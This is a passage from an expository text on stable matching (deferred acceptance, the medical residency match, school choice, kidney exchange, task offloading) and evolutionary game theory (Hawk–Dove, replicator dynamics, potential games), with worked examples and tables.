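| Round | Proposals | Rejection | Held after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a to X, b to X, c to Y | X rejects a | b at X, c at Y |
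| 2 | a to Y | Y rejects c | a at Y, b at X |
| 3 | c to X | X rejects c | a at Y, b at X |
| 4 | c to Z | None | a at Y, b at X, c at Z |

Delaying acceptance kept a and Y from forming a blocking pair. If the servers had had to accept permanently in round 1, Y would have taken c and a would have ended up at Z, even though a prefers Y to Z and Y prefers a to c.

The procedure must stop because no task proposes to the same server twice, so three tasks and three servers allow at most nine proposals. Gale and Shapley showed that the procedure takes at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds when each side has n agents and all find one another acceptable, which gives five rounds in this case.

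To see why the result is stable, suppose a task prefers some server to the one it ends up with. The task must have proposed to that server earlier and been rejected. A server rejects an acceptable task only for one it ranks higher, and it later replaces that one only with a task it ranks higher still. The server therefore prefers its final task to the one it rejected, so the server and the rejected task cannot form a blocking pair.

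### Why it matters who proposes

In the example above, the result is the same if the servers propose. Other cases have several stable matchings, like this one, which relabels an example from Gale and Shapley:

| Task | Ranking | Server | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | X, Y, Z | X | b, c, a |
| b | Y, Z, X | Y | c, a, b |
| c | Z, X, Y | Z | a, b, c |

If the tasks propose, each task immediately gets its first choice and each server gets its last. The reverse happens if the servers propose. A third stable matching (a–Y, b–Z and c–X) gives every task and server its second choice.

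Deferred acceptance gives every proposer the best partner it could have in any stable matching. A server is possible for a task if at least one stable matching pairs them. Suppose that no task has yet been rejected by a possible server, and that X now rejects a because it prefers b. Since b is proposing to X, every server that b likes better has already rejected it, so none of those was possible for b. Any stable matching that paired a with X would therefore leave b worse off than with X. But X prefers b to a, so b and X would block that matching, which means X was not possible for a. The same reasoning covers every later rejection, so no task is ever rejected by a possible server.

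The side that receives proposals gets its worst stable partners. Suppose the tasks propose and server X is matched with task a, but another stable matching gives X a task it ranks below a. In that matching, a has a different server, which a ranks below X because X is the best server a can get in any stable matching. Then a and X would prefer each other to their assigned partners, so that matching would not be stable.

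Changing which side proposes can change who is matched with whom, but not who is left unmatched. D. G. McVitie and L. B. Wilson proved in 1970 that the same agents are unmatched in every stable matching.

### When it pays to misreport

Agents usually know their own preferences but not other agents', so a matching procedure has to rely on the preferences they report. When each agent wants one partner, a proposer can never do better than by reporting its true ranking, whatever the others report. A proposer loses nothing by trying its favourite first, because its second choice has not yet committed to anyone and will still consider it later.

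This protection disappears if acceptances are binding. In the first example, task a would then get only Z if it ranked its true first choice, X, first, but it would get Y if it ranked Y first.

Even with deferred acceptance, the side that receives proposals may gain by misreporting its preferences. In the second example, X gets its last choice, a, when the tasks propose. Suppose X instead refuses every task except b. Task a then proposes to Y, which drops b. Task b moves to Z, which drops c. Task c proposes to X, is refused, and moves to Y, which drops a. Task a moves to Z, which drops b, and b proposes to X. All three servers now have their first choice.

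Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can make it best for every participant to report its true preferences. An example with two tasks and two servers shows this. Task a prefers server X and task b prefers server Y, but X prefers b and Y prefers a. One stable matching gives both tasks their first choice, and the other gives both servers theirs. If the procedure picks the tasks' favourite, X can gain by claiming that a is unacceptable, because the only stable matching for the reported preferences then pairs X with b. If it picks the servers' favourite, a can gain by claiming that Y is unacceptable.

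But a server needs to know much about the other agents' rankings to do this safely. If b had found X unacceptable, X would have been left unmatched. A proposer needs to know only its own preferences. A clearing house that runs the procedure centrally needs a ranking from every agent on both sides and, if some agents can take several partners, how many each can take.

### Servers with several slots

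A server with q slots holds its best q proposals and rejects the rest. If X has two slots in the first example, it keeps both a and b in round 1, Y keeps c, and all three tasks get their first choice.

The proof of stability still works if the server's preferences are responsive, meaning that when it fills a slot, it prefers the higher-ranked of two tasks, whatever else it is running. The modeller can then treat each slot as a separate server with the same ranking.

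The tasks can still safely report their true preferences when they propose. However, *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth, 1985) showed that no stable procedure makes truthful reporting safe for agents with several places, even when those agents propose.

Suppose server S has two slots and ranks three tasks p, q, r, while server T has one slot and ranks them q, p, r. Task p prefers T, and the other two prefer S. If the servers propose honestly, S makes offers to p and q, and T makes an offer to q. Task q rejects T, so T makes an offer to p, which leaves S for T. S then fills its empty slot with r and ends up with q and r. If S instead leaves q off its list, it makes offers to p and r, T gets q, and no further offers follow. S prefers this result because it has p and r rather than q and r. When S was honest, it lost p because its offer to q led T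 to make an offer to p. A server may also gain by hiding some of its slots, as Tayfun Sönmez proved in 1997.

### Couples and neighbours

A stable matching may not exist when one agent's choice depends on another's. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth, 2007) reproduces a small example by Bettina Klaus and Flip Klijn with two hospitals, a single doctor and a couple. Each hospital has one position. The couple will accept jobs only if the first partner works at hospital 1 and the second at hospital 2. The single doctor prefers hospital 1 but would accept either. Hospital 1 prefers the couple's first partner to the single doctor, and hospital 2 prefers the single doctor to the couple's second partner.

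If the couple takes both jobs, hospital 2 prefers the single doctor, who has no job. If it hires the single doctor, the couple leaves, and the single doctor moves to the empty position at hospital 1. Hospital 2 is then vacant, so the couple can take both jobs again. No matching in this example is stable. Deciding whether a market with couples has a stable matching is NP-hard in general.

Computing tasks often affect one another because they share a server. Suppose server X divides 12 units of computing speed equally among its tasks, and server Y offers 5 units to a single task. Three tasks all propose to X because it offers up to 12 units. If X has three slots, it holds them all and the procedure stops. Each task then gets only 4 units, while any one of them could get 5 at Y, so the rankings that were correct when the tasks proposed are now wrong.

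This example has a stable outcome, with two tasks at X and one at Y, but others have none. Suppose one task runs faster on the same server as a second task because it can reuse the second task's data, but the second runs faster when the first is elsewhere. If both servers have room, the first task keeps moving to the second's server, and the second keeps moving away.

Engineers often respond by using a weaker kind of stability. *Joint Semantic Transmission and Resource Allocation for Intelligent Computation Task Offloading* (2025) starts from a random matching and looks for swaps, in which two agents exchange places. In the usual definition, a swap goes ahead only if it helps at least one of the agents and servers involved and hurts none of them. When no such swaps remain, a task may still gain by moving on its own to a free slot, so the matching may not be stable in Gale and Shapley's sense.

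### Matching with money

Agents who can pay one another can negotiate the terms of a match. Shapley and Shubik, in *The Assignment Game I* (1971), modelled a market in which each seller has one item, each buyer wants one, and a buyer and seller can agree on any price.

Suppose three owners each have an idle server that is worth nothing to them. The table, adapted from one of Shapley and Shubik's examples, gives each server's value in dollars to each of three buyers.

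| | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Server X** | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| **Server Y** | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| **Server Z** | 20 | 30 | 0 |

The best assignment gives X to buyer 2, Y to buyer 3 and Z to buyer 1, for a total of 160. Starting with the most valuable pair, Y and buyer 2, would yield at most 140.

A linear program can find the best assignment. Let a(i, j) be the value of server i to buyer j, and let x(i, j) be the fraction of the server that the buyer gets. The program maximises

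Σ a(i, j) × x(i, j),

where no server gives out more than one unit in total and no buyer receives more than one. Although the program allows fractions, it always has an optimal solution without them.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual chooses a gain u(i) for each owner and v(j) for each buyer, none of them negative. It makes the sum of these gains as small as possible, subject to

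u(i) + v(j) ≥ a(i, j) for every server i and buyer j.

The smallest sum equals the best total, 160, so the gains divide exactly what the market can produce. The constraints ensure that no owner and buyer could both do better by dealing with each other. A larger group can do no more than split into owner-buyer pairs and pool their gains, so the solutions to the dual are exactly the core. This means checking nine pairs is enough, rather than all 63 groups that six players can form.

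Because the servers are worth nothing to their owners when idle, each owner's gain equals the server's price. Prices of 40, 57 and 5 for X, Y and Z are in the core. At these prices, buyer 1 would gain 10 from X, 13 from Y and 15 from Z, and so chooses Z. Buyer 2 gains most from X, and buyer 3 gains only from Y. Each buyer therefore finds the right server by comparing gains at these prices.

Other prices also work. X can cost anywhere from 30 to 50, Y from 50 to 60 and Z from 0 to 10, although not in every combination. All three prices can be at their lowest together, which is best for every buyer, or at their highest together, which is best for every owner. Each side therefore has a favourite core outcome, as it has a favourite stable matching when there is no money.

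Deferred acceptance can also set prices. In a model by Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford, firms propose wages to workers and raise the offers that workers reject. The result is stable if workers are substitutes, meaning that losing one worker never makes a firm want to withdraw its offer to another.

### The market for new doctors

American hospitals were using a form of deferred acceptance ten years before Gale and Shapley published theirs. According to Roth's 2007 review, hospitals had competed for new doctors by hiring them earlier and earlier, and by 1945 they were hiring students almost two years before graduation. Medical schools then agreed to withhold information about students until a fixed date. Hospitals responded by demanding immediate answers to their offers, because a hospital that waited for a refusal often found its next choice had already taken another job.

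A central clearing house, now called the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), replaced this system in 1952. Applicants and hospital training programmes interview each other and then submit rankings. Roth showed in 1984 that the original algorithm was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing. When it awarded Roth and Shapley the economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2012) discussed how Roth had recognised that the theory was relevant in practice.

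Britain provides some evidence that stability matters. Regions of its National Health Service set up clearing houses that used different algorithms. Most of those that produced unstable matchings failed, while those that produced stable ones survived. The regions also differed in other ways, but laboratory experiments could compare the algorithms under controlled conditions.

In the 1990s, American students began to suspect that the algorithm favoured hospitals and that honest rankings might hurt them. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson designed a new algorithm in which applicants propose, and the NRMP adopted it for 1998. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* explains that the theory did not apply directly, because the market included couples, programmes that wanted an even number of doctors, and vacancies that could pass from one programme to another. The new algorithm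 first makes proposals and then tries to resolve the remaining blocking pairs one at a time.

Roth and Peranson (1997), in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, ran the old and new algorithms on rankings from five earlier years. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants would have received a different match. Similarly few applicants could have gained by shortening their lists under the old algorithm, and one who cut the list one programme too short would have had no job.

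Few applicants' matches depend on which side proposes, mainly because applicants can attend only a limited number of interviews. In simulated markets with unrelated preferences and more than 10,000 applicants, switching the proposing side changed the matches of fewer than 0.1 per cent of applicants when each ranked 15 programmes. With about 100 positions and lists of 10, the figure was about 2 per cent. The choice of proposing side therefore matters more in a small market or one where agents can rank many partners.

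Couples have also caused fewer problems in practice than the theory allows. Roth reported in 2007 that the algorithm had failed to find a stable matching fewer than half a dozen times in ten years across the NRMP and the dozens of other labour markets that adopted the new design.

The 2026 match was the largest so far. According to the NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers*, 48,050 applicants submitted rankings and programmes offered 44,344 positions, of which the match filled 93.5 per cent. The NRMP's *November 2026 Illuminator Newsletter* counts 6,809 separate programme tracks.

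| Group | Submitted rankings | Matched to a first-year position |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 48,050 | 79.8 per cent |
| Seniors at US medical (MD) schools | 20,934 | 93.5 per cent |
| Seniors at US osteopathic (DO) schools | 8,503 | 93.2 per cent |
| US citizens trained abroad | 4,210 | 70.0 per cent |
| Other graduates trained abroad | 11,944 | 56.4 per cent |

There were also 1,258 couples, and 93.0 per cent of them matched.

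Although there were more applicants than first-year positions, 2,772 positions stayed empty. A stable matching can leave an applicant without a job and a programme with a vacancy if at least one of them did not list the other. Choosing a different stable matching would not fill the vacancies, at least in a market without couples or other links. Roth proved in 1986 that a hospital with an empty position in one stable matching gets the same doctors in all of them. Hospitals offered nearly all of the 2026 vacancies in a second process after the match.

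In 2002, former residents filed an antitrust suit alleging that the match was a conspiracy to hold down pay. Muriel Niederle and Roth found that pay did not differ between medical specialties with and without a central match. In 2004, Congress passed a law confirming that the match does not violate antitrust rules.

### School places and kidneys

New York began using deferred acceptance for its high schools in 2003, and Boston adopted it for pupils entering school in 2006. Schools in New York ranked students and could act strategically, while schools in Boston did neither. Deferred acceptance appealed to Boston mainly because it let families list their true preferences without having to outguess one another.

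A stable matching can be wasteful when only the students' welfare counts. Suppose three schools have one place each.

| Student | Ranking | School | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | 3, 1, 2 |
| 2 | B, A, C | B | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | B, A, C | C | 1, 2, 3 |

If the students propose, student 1 gets B, student 2 gets C and student 3 gets A. Students 1 and 3 would both get their first choice by swapping, and student 2 would be no worse off. But student 2 and B would then form a blocking pair, because student 2 prefers B to C and B ranks student 2 above student 3.

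If B's ranking reflects a real judgement, that is a reason to respect it. But schools often treat many students as equal and order them by lottery, in which case the swap would do no harm. Using New York's submitted rankings, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Roth estimated that such exchanges could have helped as many as 6,000 of about 90,000 students. In Boston, there was almost nothing to gain from them. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth also proved that if a procedure makes some students better off than deferred acceptance with a fixed tie-breaking rule, and none worse off, it can't also make it safe for students to rank schools honestly.

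Top trading cycles, an alternative that Roth's review attributes to David Gale, makes these exchanges directly. Each student points to their favourite school, and each school points to the student it ranks highest. Student 1 points to A, A points to student 3, student 3 points to B, and B points to student 1. Each student in this cycle gets the school they point to and leaves with it, and the process repeats for the others. Students can't gain by misreporting their preferences, and no further exchange could help one student without hurting another, but the result may not be stable.

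The New England Program for Kidney Exchange started from the same idea. A patient may have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. In an exchange, that donor gives to another patient, whose own donor gives to the first patient or to the next one in a cycle. Hospitals usually carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can withdraw after their own patient has received a kidney. This makes long cycles hard to arrange, since a cycle of just three patients and their donors needs six operations.

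An exchange that allows only two-way swaps is more like Gale and Shapley's roommate problem, in which agents form pairs within a single group. A roommate problem may have no stable matching. Suppose agent 1 most wants to share with agent 2, agent 2 with agent 3, and agent 3 with agent 1, and all three rank agent 4 last. Whoever shares with agent 4 is another agent's first choice, so those two will always want to leave their partners for each other.

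### Sending computing tasks to servers

Vehicles and phones can save time or battery power by offloading computing tasks to nearby servers. *Joint Computing Resource Allocation and Task Offloading in Vehicular Fog Computing Systems* (2025) matches vehicles to servers using a form of deferred acceptance. The system first sets how much computing capacity to allocate. Each vehicle then proposes to the server it ranks highest, the servers keep the vehicles that qualify, and the rest propose again. The paper proves that this process ends in a stable matching.

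Matching can also be one stage of a larger model. *Hierarchical Online Optimization Approach for IRS-enabled Low-altitude MEC in Vehicular Networks* (2025) uses it for the followers' decisions in a Stackelberg game. In each time slot, every task ranks two servers and goes to at most one of them, while each server can take several tasks. *Online Collaborative Resource Allocation and Task Offloading for Multi-access Edge Computing* (2025) improves an initial matching through swaps, then removes some assignments if this saves energy.

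Such a system has to rematch tasks whenever vehicles move or new tasks arrive. Deferred acceptance suits this because it needs only a modest number of messages, but its guarantees depend on the rankings staying fixed while it runs. If tasks slow one another down, the rankings may change, so a designer needs to check that the servers' capacity rules prevent this or use a model that combines matching with congestion.

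### Pairing without a clearing house

Agents who pair up on their own may never reach a stable matching. In the example with two tasks and two servers, a prefers X, b prefers Y, X prefers b and Y prefers a. Suppose a starts at X, and b and Y are free.

1. X drops a and takes b, which prefers X to having no server.
2. b leaves X for Y.
3. Y drops b and takes a.
4. a leaves Y for X, and everyone is back where they started.

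Each step makes both members of the new pair better off, yet the agents can repeat the cycle forever. If b had gone straight to Y at the start, the matching would have been stable. Roth and John Vande Vate proved in 1990 that some sequence of blocking pairs always leads from any matching to a stable one. If the next blocking pair forms at random, the agents therefore reach stability with probability 1. This takes two steps on average in this example, but Heiner Ackermann and colleagues proved in 2011 that the expected number of steps grows exponentially in some larger markets.

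Cycles cannot occur if both sides value each pair in the same way, as when a device and a base station both prefer the faster connection. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Logbook Algorithmic Game Theory* (2024) notes that such a matching problem is an ordinal potential game, so every sequence of improvements ends.

Even agents who follow the rules of deferred acceptance can run out of time. Roth describes how American clinical psychologists once filled training positions by telephone on a single day. Employers made offers from 9 a.m., and candidates could hold only one at a time. The market closed at 4 p.m., even if employers still had offers to make. Employers therefore looked for candidates who would promise in advance to accept immediately, and candidates had to decide whether to promise before they knew what other offers they might get. The psychologists switched to a central clearing house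 in 1999.

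## Evolutionary games: strategies that spread through a population

Players in an evolutionary game need no foresight, unlike the candidates in the psychologists' telephone market. The model tracks the share of the population using each strategy, and a strategy's share grows while its payoff is above the population average. In biology, the payoff is reproductive success, or fitness, and offspring inherit their parents' strategies. Among people or devices, a strategy spreads because others copy it or learn that it yields a good payoff.

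### Why animals hold back in fights

In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, and a snake that bit its rivals might seem bound to win more mates, so the accepted explanation that restraint helps the species survive was unsatisfying. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) therefore looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), their term for a strategy that no rare mutant can displace once most of the population has adopted it.

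Let E(J, I) be the average payoff of strategy J against strategy I. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I),

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

Rare mutants meet almost only followers of I, so the first condition is often sufficient. If mutants do exactly as well as followers of I, they can become more common by chance until they start to meet one another. The second condition ensures that they then do worse than followers of I.

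Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. A win added 60 to a strategy's payoff and a serious injury subtracted 100. Hawks, which always attack, averaged −19.5 against one another. Mice, which flee at the first attack, averaged 19.5 against Hawks and could therefore invade a population of them. Retaliators, which attack only if attacked, averaged 29.0 against one another, and no other strategy averaged more against them.

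Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), but it narrowly fails their definition. Retaliators and Mice both earn 29.0 against either strategy, so Mice can increase by random drift. Once Mice exceed 7 per cent of the population, a strategy that sometimes attacks to test its opponent replaces Retaliator as the most common.

### Hawks and Doves

A simpler game has become the standard example. Two animals contest a prize worth 4. Two Doves settle peacefully and get 2 each on average. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove. Two Hawks fight until one is injured. The winner gets 4 and the injured Hawk loses 10, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3.

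| Payoff to the row animal | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

If a share p of the population are Hawks, a Hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p on average and a Dove earns 2 − 2p. The two payoffs are equal at p = 0.4. Below that share Hawks earn more and spread, and above it Doves do.

The mixed strategy "play Hawk 40 per cent of the time" is an ESS. Every strategy earns 1.2 against it, so the second condition decides. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability q, the 40 per cent strategy earns more than the mutant does by

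(0.4 − q)(2 − 5q) = 5(0.4 − q)²,

which is positive for every q other than 0.4. A population in which 40 per cent are always Hawks and the rest always Doves has the same payoffs.

When the cost of a fight, C, exceeds the value of the prize, V, the stable share of Hawks is V/C. Garrido-Merchán points out that the level of aggression can therefore change only if the prize or the cost does. A higher cost leaves the animals better off on average. With a prize of 4, raising the cost from 10 to 20 cuts the share of Hawks from 40 to 20 per cent and raises the average payoff from 1.2 to 1.6. A population of only Doves would average 2, but Hawks would invade it.

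*The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) showed that a visible difference between contestants can settle a contest even if it has no bearing on who would win a fight. Suppose every animal plays Hawk if it arrived first and Dove if it arrived second. The first to arrive gets 4 and would get 2 by playing Dove. The second gets 0 and would get −3 by playing Hawk. The rule is therefore an ESS, and the average payoff is 2. The opposite rule, under which the first to arrive gives way, is just as stable.

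### The replicator equation

An ESS is a state that resists invasion, but the definition does not describe how a population gets there. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied the missing motion. Let nᵢ be the number of individuals that use strategy i, and suppose that this number grows at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff fᵢ. The whole population N then grows at the average payoff f̄. The share xᵢ = nᵢ/N grows at the difference between the two rates, so

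dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

This is the replicator equation. For Hawks and Doves it becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2 − 5p),

which is positive when p is below 0.4 and negative when it is above.

A strategy with no users stays at a share of zero, however well it would do. *Evolutionary games on graphs* classifies such dynamics as non-innovative. New strategies have to come from outside the equation, through mutation or experiment.

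### Copying and learning

The replicator equation can also arise from imitation, without reproduction. Suppose that each person in a population occasionally meets another at random and compares payoffs. If the other person earns more, the first switches to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Users of strategies i and j meet at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ, so the net flow from j to i is proportional to xᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ). Adding up these flows over all j gives xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), which is the replicator equation up to a constant that sets the speed.

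An agent that never observes other agents can follow the same path on average. One rule that does this is cross-learning, which uses payoffs between 0 and 1. After choosing an action that has probability π and receiving a payoff u, the agent raises that probability by αu(1 − π), where α is a small step size, and scales down the other probabilities so that the total stays at 1. The expected change in an action's probability is απ times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the agent's average payoff. Garrido-Merchán cites a 1997 theorem by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin that as α shrinks, the agent's probabilities follow the replicator equation over any fixed period, but not necessarily forever.

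These agents need little information. An imitator needs one other user's strategy and payoff, and a cross-learner needs only its own payoff. Neither has to know the payoff table, how many other users there are or what those users want. If agents also keep exploring at random, an extra term pushes the mix of strategies towards equal shares, and the resting points become quantal response equilibria instead of Nash equilibria.

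### Which equilibria are stable

Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, because no strategy can earn more against it than it earns against itself. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator equation, because all strategies in use earn the same. The converse of each statement is false. For example, a population of only Doves is at rest because there are no Hawks to multiply, but it is not a Nash equilibrium.

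A rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium cannot be stable, because some unused strategy would earn more than the population average there. Even a tiny group using that strategy would grow and move the population away from the rest point. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* gives a related theorem that if a population starts with every strategy in use and settles at a point, that point is a Nash equilibrium.

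Taylor and Jonker proved, for all but some borderline cases, that a population near an ESS returns to it. Let pᵢ be the shares at the ESS. The sum Σ pᵢ log xᵢ is highest when the population is exactly at the ESS. Under the replicator equation, this sum changes at a rate of Σ pᵢfᵢ − f̄, the amount by which the ESS mixture's payoff would exceed the current population's average. Near an ESS this rate is positive, so the sum keeps rising toward its maximum. In Hawk–Dove, the rate is the same 5(0.4 − p)² as before.

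But a population can also return to a state that is not an ESS. Taylor and Jonker's example has three strategies.

| Payoff to the row strategy | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **2** | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 1 | 4 | 3 |

All three strategies earn the same when their shares are 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35. Now add a small group of mutants, of whom 18 in 35 use strategy 1 and the rest use strategy 2. The mutants average 2.26 against one another, while the original population averages 2.24 against them, so the original mix is not an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). But the mutants cannot invade, because almost all of their advantage goes to those using strategy 2. These multiply, the group's proportions change, and the population spirals back to its original mix. The mutants could invade only if they shared their gains so that the group's proportions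 stayed the same.

Stability also depends on whether there is one population or several. If any farmer can meet any other at a well, the original well game has a stable mix in which half pump heavily, and each farmer averages 4.5. Suppose instead that upstream farmers always meet downstream farmers and the two groups learn separately. If slightly more than half of the upstream farmers pump heavily, downstream farmers do better by pumping lightly, which makes heavy pumping still more attractive upstream. Play moves away from the even mix until one population pumps heavily and the other lightly, and the average rises to 5.5. *Higher Order Game Dynamics (2012)* states that, in general, when populations are separate, the replicator equation returns to a state after every small disturbance exactly when the state is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who changed strategy would do worse.

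### Populations that go round in circles

A game with two strategies always has an ESS, barring exact ties, but Maynard Smith reported that a game with three may have none. In rock–paper–scissors, for example, if most of the population plays Rock, Paper spreads, then Scissors, then Rock again. When a win gains as much as a loss costs, the replicator equation keeps the product of the three strategies' shares constant, so the population cycles around equal shares forever without spiralling in or out. Garrido-Merchán (2026) simulated this from shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. After 50,000 small steps, the product had changed by only 0.015 per cent.

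If a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, equal shares are an ESS and the population spirals in towards them; if it adds less, the population spirals outwards. When whole generations change at once, the population moves in straight jumps that can overshoot the curved path, and Taylor and Jonker give an example in which the overshooting makes even an ESS unstable.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, looked for such cycles among students. They ran 11 sessions with groups of eight, and each session had 25 paid periods of three minutes. Every student played against the average choice of the others, and a colour map showed which choices were currently paying best. In some treatments the students could change their choices at any moment, and in others they moved in rounds.

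The Nash equilibrium in every payoff table was a quarter Rock, a quarter Paper and half Scissors. In one table this was an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), so cycles should have died out. In two others it was unstable, so cycles should have persisted, running in opposite directions in the two tables.

With continuous but gradual adjustment, the groups typically cycled about ten times per period, in the predicted direction each time the payoff table changed. The cycles were larger in the unstable games. In the stable game they shrank but never vanished, and groups stayed about 0.10 away from the equilibrium even in later periods. The cycles don't show up in the averages over time. In the stable game with gradual adjustment, students chose Rock 23.6 per cent of the time, Paper 26.5 per cent and Scissors 50.0 per cent on average, which is close to the equilibrium.

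In the unstable games, the replicator equation predicts that cycles will grow until nearly everybody makes the same choice at once. The real cycles stayed much smaller, and a model in which people move towards their best response with some error fitted them better.

Cason and colleagues saw no clear cycles in the stable game when students moved in rounds, but *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game" (2013)* argues that errors in the counting method hid significant cycles. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, also found cycles. They had 360 students play 300 rounds in groups of six, with random pairing, and each student saw only their own result after each round. The groups completed a cycle about once every 32 to 56 rounds, depending on the payoffs, including in games where equal shares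 are an ESS. Winners tended to repeat their choice, and in most treatments losers tended to switch to whatever would have beaten their opponent. These habits were enough to reproduce the measured cycling speeds.

### Sharing two networks

Sun and colleagues note that researchers also use game theory to study how phones and vehicles choose among wireless networks. Suppose a large population of phones, with total size set to 1, can use either of two networks with capacities of 6 and 3, and each network divides its capacity equally among its users. If a share x of the phones uses the network with capacity 6, each of them gets 6/x, and each phone on the other network gets 3/(1 − x).

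| Share on the larger network | Payoff on the larger | Payoff on the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12 | 6 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4/5 | 7.5 | 15 |

The replicator equation simplifies to

dx/dt = 6 − 9x,

so the population approaches x = 2/3 from either side, and the remaining gap shrinks exponentially. The phones can reach this split by comparing speeds in pairs, without knowing either capacity. Spectrum access works the same way. If users share several radio channels on these terms, each channel ends up with users in proportion to its capacity.

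### Climbing a potential

The network example cannot cycle, and William Sandholm (1997), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, explains why. Like a game with finitely many players, a population game can have a potential. It is a function of the shares whose rate of change with respect to each share equals that strategy's payoff. For the two networks it is

6 log x + 3 log(1 − x),

which is highest at x = 2/3.

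Sandholm proved that the potential rises under any adjustment rule that makes strategies' growth rates correlate positively with their payoffs. The population therefore cannot return to a state it has left. Under the replicator equation, the potential rises at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs across the population, so it stops rising only when all strategies in use earn the same. If the rule also ensures that people eventually take up any better option, the population always approaches Nash equilibria. The replicator equation does not meet this second condition, because it cannot revive an unused strategy.

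A population game with smooth payoffs has a potential if an extra user of strategy i affects the payoff of j as much as an extra user of j affects the payoff of i. Congestion games meet this condition because drivers on two routes slow each other down only on the roads the routes share. Every game in which a single population has two strategies also meets it, but rock–paper–scissors does not. *Potential in population games (2026)* broadens the definition of a potential to cover several earlier ones.

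The phones' total payoff is 9 at every split that uses both networks, so it stays the same while the potential rises. Sandholm shows that total payoff and potential rise together in a class of games that includes roads whose travel times are all equally sensitive to traffic. If one road takes x hours and another takes 2(1 − x), drivers settle at x = 2/3, which also minimises their total time. Pigou's two roads are not in this class because only one slows down with use.

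A population can also get stuck with a worse strategy. Suppose that two devices earn 4 each if both use a new radio protocol, while the old protocol always earns 3 and a device that uses the new one alone earns 1. If a share x of the population uses the new protocol, it earns 1 + 3x on average, so it spreads only if more than two thirds already use it. Random mistakes don't necessarily help. Garrido-Merchán calculated how two players with these payoffs behave under log-linear learning. At β = 2, both use the old protocol 85 per cent of the time and both use the new one 12 per cent of the time.

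### Small populations reward harming others

The standard definition of an ESS assumes a population so large that one mutant has no effect on the average payoff of the rest. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition to smaller populations, where a mutant can get ahead by hurting others more than it hurts itself.

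Suppose that Ana and Ben are the only farmers and each copies whoever earned more last season. If Ana pumps heavily and Ben lightly, she earns 8 and he earns 3. Ben then copies her, which lowers his profit by 2 and hers by 7, so both earn 1. If either returned to light pumping, that farmer would earn 3 and the other 8, and imitation would soon restore heavy pumping.

This trap depends on the number of farmers. Suppose everyone pumps heavily and one farmer switches to light pumping, which earns 3. If there are four farmers, paired at random, the other three average 3.33, so nobody copies the switch. If there are six, the other five average only 2.4, so light pumping spreads.

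Firms that compete in one market can behave in the same way. Milton Friedman had argued that economists may assume firms maximise profits because those that don't will fail. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, replied that this need not hold when firms have market power. For example, the two firms that face a price of 12 minus their total output each produce 4 and earn 16 in the Nash equilibrium. If one raises its output to 5, it earns 15 but its rival earns only 12. If survival depends on earning more than the rival, the only output that no mutant can beat is 6 each, which drives the price to zero and leaves both firms with no profit.

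Letting devices copy the best performer is therefore risky in a system with only a few of them. A transmitter that raises its power may rank first because it has drowned out the others.

### Controlling power and water

The replicator equation can also divide a fixed supply without a population of users. A control engineer treats each generator's share of total output as a strategy's share of a population, and sets its payoff to minus the cost of its next megawatt-hour. Suppose two generators must supply 100 megawatts. The next megawatt-hour costs 20 + 0.2a dollars from generator A when its output is a, and 10 + 0.3b dollars from generator B when its output is b. Output shifts towards the generator whose next megawatt-hour is cheaper until A produces 40 megawatts and B produces 60, when the next megawatt-hour costs $28 from either.

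This is also the cheapest way to meet the demand, because the potential is minus the total cost. Supply always equals 100, since one generator gains exactly what the other loses. With many generators, each can trade output with just its neighbours, as long as the links connect them all. The same method can divide a flow of water among reservoirs if emptier reservoirs get higher payoffs.

The engineer has to keep every share above zero, because an idle generator would never restart. Sandholm describes an alternative, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, in which agents switch to any strategy that earns more than average, even one nobody uses. *Mixed-strategy learning with continuous action sets* (Perkins, Mertikopoulos and Leslie, 2017) gives a learning algorithm for other controllers, which must choose from a continuous range of settings. The algorithm provably converges when the game has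 a potential.

### Are these models too slow, or too biological?

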